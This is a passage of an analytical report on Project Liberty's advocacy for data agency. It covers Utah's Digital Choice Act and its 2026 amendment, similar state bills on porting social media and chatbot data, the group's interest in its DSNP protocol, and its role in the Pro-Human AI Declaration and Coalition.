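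Most of these systems help people deal with the state or with banks. X-Road can save Nadia from giving her address to five agencies, but it has no effect on what a chatbot company stores about her. The toolkit recommends that governments let people manage data "generated outside the purview of the state", but it gives no example of a government getting a large social media or AI company to connect to such a system.

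The two organisations then interviewed officials from 13 governments, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and Kenya. *Building Digital Infrastructure Ready for the AI Era* (Project Liberty Institute and Global Solutions Initiative, 2026) reports that more than half of the governments name digital sovereignty, particularly less reliance on foreign technology providers, as a top priority. The Institute argues that sovereignty begins with citizens' control over their data, but a government can move every record onto domestic servers without giving citizens that control.

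Demand from citizens looks uncertain too. Citizens in Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia and Kenya currently put convenience ahead of privacy, according to the same interviews. The interviews covered one or two government bodies per country, and the report puts the number of governments that answered its follow-up survey at seven in one place and ten in another. The report is a useful collection of officials' experiences, but it can't show that governments in general want data agency.

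### What became of the recommendations

The blueprint's 24-month period ended in November 2026. The clearest progress is on the guidebook for policymakers, since the May 2025 toolkit serves much of the same purpose and its foreword describes it as inspired by the Task Force's recommendations. The guidebook was also supposed to explain how governments could buy technology responsibly and invest alongside private companies, but the toolkit has little on either and leaves financing for later work.

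In May 2025, the toolkit still listed the economic impact study as a next step. Under Recommendation 10, the study was to project growth and productivity over 20 years. The June 2026 report is a qualitative summary of interviews and makes no such projections, so it is not that study. The Institute has also supported a series of essays from Stanford. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) examines how very advanced AI could change the economy, but not what public digital infrastructure would cost or return.

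The ownership model was due in 2025. That July, the Institute's cooperatives report called on policymakers to provide clear legal frameworks but didn't draft any. The June 2026 report has no model law either. It recommends that countries recognise each other's rules above a shared minimum, which is easier to negotiate than a single law on data ownership but gives citizens less certainty about their rights.

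The proposed investment fund was to raise between $200 million and $500 million for start-ups. The blueprint recommended only "investigating the creation" of one, so the Institute could carry out the recommendation even if nobody invested. Neither the toolkit nor the June 2026 report mentions the fund, but both are about public systems, so the omission is only weak evidence that the idea has been dropped.

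The Institute's research on cooperatives also partly fulfills the Task Force's request for case studies of new business models. The Institute has made more visible progress on guides and research, which it can produce itself, than on recommendations that need legislators or investors to act.

### Recommending what Project Liberty builds

Project Liberty may have a financial interest in its own advocacy, most directly when the Institute recommends infrastructure, because its sister organisation, Project Liberty Labs, builds open, decentralised protocols.

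*Digital Infrastructure Solutions to Advance Data Agency* (Nicole, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), the interim version of the toolkit, names DSNP alongside India Stack and Solid, another system for giving people control of their data. It credits all three with "promising practices in empowering individuals with unprecedented control over their data". This is generous to DSNP, which gives users little control over who reads their data.

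A policy brief for the G7, *Innovating Digital Infrastructure* (Kastrop, Bell and colleagues, 2025), was more direct, proposing that governments "mandate using open-source, interoperable, and decentralized protocols". DSNP fits this description, and two of the brief's five authors worked for the Institute. The experts consulted for the toolkit included the chief technology officer of MeWe, Frequency's main user. The chief architect of DSNP and Frequency spoke at the Institute's workshop on infrastructure at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (Digital Watch, *WS #271 Data Agency Scaling Next Gen Digital Economy Infrastructure*).

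The Institute discloses near the front of its papers that it looks after DSNP, which they call "a public-interest infrastructure protocol available as a public utility". In effect, it argues that promoting an open standard is a public service because nobody has to pay to use one. This argument has some merit, because a government that adopted DSNP could hire any company to build on it. But an open standard can still bring in money for the company that knows it best, and the disclosure doesn't mention Project Liberty's commercial work.

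The recommendations are less self-serving than this might suggest. The toolkit advises governments to mix open and closed elements and doesn't tell them to adopt DSNP. The June 2026 report names X-Road and MOSIP, an open-source identity platform, as the protocols that governments such as Senegal and South Africa are adopting or testing. Neither belongs to Project Liberty, and governments already use both, but not DSNP.

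## The campaign for laws and international cooperation

Project Liberty has campaigned in American state legislatures for a law that makes social media companies exchange data with their rivals, a measure that its blueprint left out. Utah passed the first such law, the Digital Choice Act, in March 2025, and South Dakota followed a year later. Neither law covers the data that people give to chatbots, and the bills that would have covered it failed to pass in Virginia and California.

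### What Utah's law requires

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) applies to any company, however small, that runs a social media service. It defines this as a public website or app where most of the content comes from account holders, who can create profiles, post and interact with each other. The definition excludes email, cloud storage and document-sharing services, and tax-exempt religious organisations don't have to comply. Only people located in Utah get rights under the Act.

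Companies have two main duties, the first of which is portability. When a user asks for her data, the company must supply it in a format that she can use and send elsewhere, as far as that is feasible. The data includes her "social graph", which the Act defines to cover her posts, comments and reactions as well as her contacts.

The second duty is interoperability. The company must run an interface that lets other companies, with a user's consent, fetch her data and learn when she posts something new. The interface must use an open protocol, meaning a public technical standard with no licence fees or patent restrictions.

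Utah lets companies keep whatever they have inferred about a user. The blueprint had left it to experts to decide who owns such inferences.

The Act doesn't mention AI. A chatbot doesn't fit the definition of a social media service, because its users talk to a model, not to each other. Nadia could use the Act to send her posts to an AI company, but not to move her conversations from ChatGPT to Claude.

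The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the Act within its existing budget. It can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If each affected user counted as a separate violation, a company that failed 10,000 users could be fined up to $25 million. The division may also publish a list of protocols that meet the Act's requirements, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had listed one or taken action against a company.

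### How the 2026 amendment changed it

Utah's legislators rewrote much of the Act before its main duties began. According to the state code, the 2025 version took effect on 1 July 2026 and the amended version replaces it on 1 July 2027. But according to a California legislative analysis, Utah delayed the law until 2027. The two accounts may differ because the amending bill strikes the 2026 date from several section headings.

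The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) makes some rules stricter. Companies will have five business days to answer a request for data, and they will have to share data continuously and in real time. But the original Act described a common system where services could "access, contribute to, and synchronize" a user's data, and the amended version keeps only "access". Under a new clause, no company has to receive data from another.

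Suppose Nadia leaves a large platform for a small app in 2028, while her friend Omar stays. If Omar is also in Utah and gives permission, the small app can fetch his new posts from the platform. But the platform doesn't have to show him Nadia's posts from the small app. He would have to join the app to see them, which is the problem interoperability was supposed to solve.

Project Liberty's *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* compares the Act to email, which is a poor comparison for the amended law because email works in both directions. The article also credits the Act with a right to make companies delete "all personal information". Utah residents already had a right to delete data they had provided to a company. The bill that created the Act, Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025), left that right unchanged and added a right to correct mistakes.

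### Project Liberty's role

Pluribus News' *Billionaire-backed group pushes for social media data portability* reported that Project Liberty helped policymakers craft the Utah law. Project Liberty says it worked with Governor Spencer Cox and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the state House. It is unclear how much of the wording came from Project Liberty, or whether the bill would have passed without its help.

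CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026), a page that collects documents on California's Digital Choice Act, lists "Project Liberty LLC", not the nonprofit Institute, as the bill's sponsor. In California, a sponsor is the outside organisation behind a bill. The committee analysis also identifies Project Liberty as the developer of DSNP and treats DSNP as the kind of protocol the bill calls for.

Neither state's text requires DSNP, and Harvard's Ash Center describes it as one of several options under the Utah law. But both texts let officials identify suitable protocols, and a company that uses one of them is legally presumed to be treating other services fairly. If officials identified DSNP as suitable, it would be more attractive to large companies, so Project Liberty has more at stake in these texts than in a general argument for portability.

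### Similar bills in other states

Project Liberty has promoted Utah's Act to legislators elsewhere. In *5 takeaways states are reshaping digital america*, a newsletter about a summit it held for state leaders, it called the Act a "policy blueprint" that other states were considering. Project Liberty also had an interest in keeping states free to pass such laws, and in June 2025 it joined more than 140 organisations in signing a letter against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

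South Dakota's governor signed a version on 10 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *SD SB111* (2026). South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 111* (2026) covers only services with more than 100 million monthly users, so MeWe would be exempt. From July 2027, users of these services can choose either a single export or a continuing one that is updated at least once a day. Like Utah's amended Act, the law doesn't require any service to import data. It also sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it.

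Virginia's bill also covered AI companies. It would have let people transfer their prompts, chat histories, uploaded files and the inferences a model had drawn about them. The state Senate passed it 40–0, as Stout recounts in *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (2026), a critical essay on the blog Truth on the Market. A House committee then voted 18–3 to table it on 9 March, according to LegiList's *SB 85* (2026).

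California's bill covered much the same AI data. It would also have required AI companies to hand over their inferences about users, apart from trade secrets, while letting social networks keep theirs. This was the most important provision in any of the bills for Project Liberty's argument about AI memory, because an agent's conclusions about a person can matter more than the transcript they came from.

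The privacy committee approved the California bill 8–2 in April 2026, although its staff wrote that the bill might be premature. They suggested a working group of experts and invited the bill's author to consider removing AI models, because it was unclear how to make them interoperable. The author kept AI models in but agreed that companies would only have to build what was "technically feasible", a phrase that could have led to years of argument. The Appropriations Committee held the bill back on 14 May. State lawyers had estimated that writing the regulations would cost up to $400,000, not including enforcement, and California was expecting large deficits.

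Several other states, including Minnesota, have considered bills about social media. New Hampshire's bill failed after a committee voted 16–0 against it. Stout described New York's as pending in committee in February 2026. South Carolina's went to a Senate committee the same month, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Digital Choice Act* (2026).

### Objections on privacy and security

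When a user exports their social graph, it includes information about their friends. Stout considers this the bills' most serious flaw. Utah's amendment addresses it by removing other people's replies from the social graph and requiring companies to get a friend's consent before sharing that friend's data in someone else's transfer.

While that amendment was still before legislators, Stout argued that requiring consent from everyone affected would make interoperability practically impossible. This seems too strong now that replies stay behind, but the rule will still limit what users can take with them. If Nadia has 300 contacts and 40 have agreed, she may be able to bring only those 40 to her new app. The Act requires the consent screen to be prominent, but the platform she is leaving designs it and has little reason to make it persuasive. California's bill included replies, so it would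 have moved more of other people's data.

Critics also raise security concerns. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that urged South Dakota's governor to veto the bill, called the required interface a "backdoor" for harvesting data. The word is misleading, because the interface is documented and opens only when a user agrees. The greater danger comes afterward, when the data's safety depends on the company that receives it. In testimony in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for: SB85*, the free-market Reason Foundation objected that companies would have to send data even to recipients whose protections they considered inadequate. It added that chat histories are often far more sensitive than social media exports.

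Utah gives transferred data weak protection. Social media companies must "reasonably secure" the data they obtain through the interface, but other recipients only have to follow their own privacy notices and security practices, so a careless company can comply by promising very little. South Dakota does better because it lets platforms set reasonable security terms for transfers and act against fraud. NetChoice says this safeguard is inadequate because the terms can't favour the platform's own service. But a platform could still require every recipient to encrypt the data, as long as it met the same standard itself.

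In California, Project Liberty and its allies replied that suitable open protocols already exist and that people need a way to leave harmful platforms. Industry groups answered that nobody has shown such a protocol to be secure at scale across many websites. Project Liberty can't use Frequency to settle this in its favour until far more people are visibly using it.

Some other objections don't match the laws that passed. NetChoice told the governor that forcing a platform to carry a competitor's content would violate the First Amendment, and Stout warned that platforms would have to admit posts from services with lax moderation. Under South Dakota's law and Utah's amended Act, platforms don't have to accept incoming data, so they can still refuse those posts. This exemption also greatly reduces what a user gains by leaving a platform. NetChoice raised other constitutional claims, including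 that a state can't take companies' data for rivals without compensation. It predicted an immediate legal challenge in South Dakota, but no lawsuit over Utah's Act was known as of early December 2026.

Stout also doubts that any of this would help consumers. He cites research that found China's interoperability rules brought them little convenience and mainly helped other large platforms expand. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects portability to disperse power. He is less convincing about AI. He argues that a ChatGPT conversation loses its meaning when it moves to Claude or Gemini, but another language model can read the transcript, and people were already moving their chatbot memories by copying and pasting. His concern that a transfer rule could expose a model's intermediate reasoning to competitors is more serious, and California's exception for trade secrets would have only partly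 addressed it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Project Liberty has also joined a much broader movement against the way companies are developing AI. In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 33 principles, including mandatory labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of extreme harm. Its supporters range from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Institute for Family Studies, and from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

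One principle, close to Project Liberty's usual concerns, would let people delete their personal data from training sets. This would affect future models but not those already trained. Another would prohibit developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until conditions on safety and public support are met.

The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition needed elaboration. It did not qualify its support for the deletion right or the ban on superintelligence, so it has endorsed stopping a whole line of research, which goes much further than anything in its blueprint. Oddly, the Institute, whose main argument is about concentrated power, had reservations about the competition provisions but none about the ban, though "elaboration" could mean that it wanted those provisions to be stronger.

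According to the press release, 83% of Americans polled agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". That statement would be hard to disagree with, and the figure doesn't show how many people would support a ban on superintelligence or fines for a social network that refuses to share data.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Project Liberty announced a more permanent alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on 15 September 2026 in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Three of the five named co-founders come from Project Liberty: McCourt, Tillemann (the Coalition's chief executive) and Galinsky (its executive director). The other two are Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Max Henderson, co-founder of Ergo Impact.

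Project Liberty is less dominant on the steering committee, where it holds one of five places alongside the Future of Life Institute, Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Member organisations include the Atlantic Council and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

The Coalition divides its work into five streams:

- coordinating AI policy at state, federal and international level
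- designing a "Pro-Human AI Stack", an architecture for safe, open and fair AI systems
- helping "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, to work together on AI
- developing campaign messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

The second and fifth streams overlap with the business of Project Liberty Labs. The first could be useful, because state bills on data have differed on basic points such as whether they cover AI and how large a company must be to be covered. So far the streams are statements of intent. Some Coalition members want to protect people's data from AI companies, while the Future of Life Institute wants to stop those companies from building superintelligence. The Coalition was less than three months old in early December 2026 and has yet to show that groups with such different priorities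 can agree on a bill.

### International work

The Institute helped take three American state legislators to Brussels and Paris from 8 to 12 December 2025 for the Transatlantic Tech Exchange. Its partners were the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on US-European relations, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. The legislators were Fiefia, from Utah, and two Democrats, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts.

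The group met Lucilla Sioli, who runs the European Commission's AI Office, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act. In Paris it met Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. The discussions covered enforcement of the AI Act, digital identity, the protection of young people online, and ways to use data without giving up privacy.

Utah had gone further than the EU on one of these subjects, the interoperability of social networks. According to the California committee's analysis, European legislators considered requiring it when they negotiated the Digital Markets Act, their 2022 competition law for the largest platforms, but settled on requiring it only for messaging services. Fiefia could therefore show the Europeans Utah's law as well as learn from theirs.

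Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Fosters Transatlantic Policy Exchange on AI* (2025) reports "substantive points of alignment" but no change in policy on either side. The exchange's stated aim was to build a lasting network of policymakers, and one week of meetings is a reasonable start. Fiefia later sponsored Utah's 2026 amendment, but the timing alone doesn't show that what he heard in Brussels influenced it.

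The blueprint had a larger aim, which was to get the fair data economy onto the G7's agenda in 2025 and into UN processes. The Institute took part in both settings. It held a workshop on data infrastructure at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy that is open to everyone from governments to campaigners. Workshops there can spread ideas, but governments don't have to adopt them because the forum doesn't make binding decisions.

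Institute staff co-wrote the 2025 policy brief for the G7, which proposed requiring open and decentralised protocols. They also worked with the Global Solutions Initiative on the infrastructure toolkit and the later interviews with officials. This went beyond attendance, because it gave officials a specific proposal to adopt or reject. But the plan was to change the agenda, and the brief only proposed a change. Showing that the plan had worked would require a G7 declaration or a UN text that adopted the proposal, and some evidence that governments got it from the Institute.

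Project Liberty has come closest to that standard in Utah, where the legislature passed a law and an independent news report connects the group to its drafting. Project Liberty's international work has given it access to officials and a chance to present proposals to them, which is much easier to arrange than a vote.
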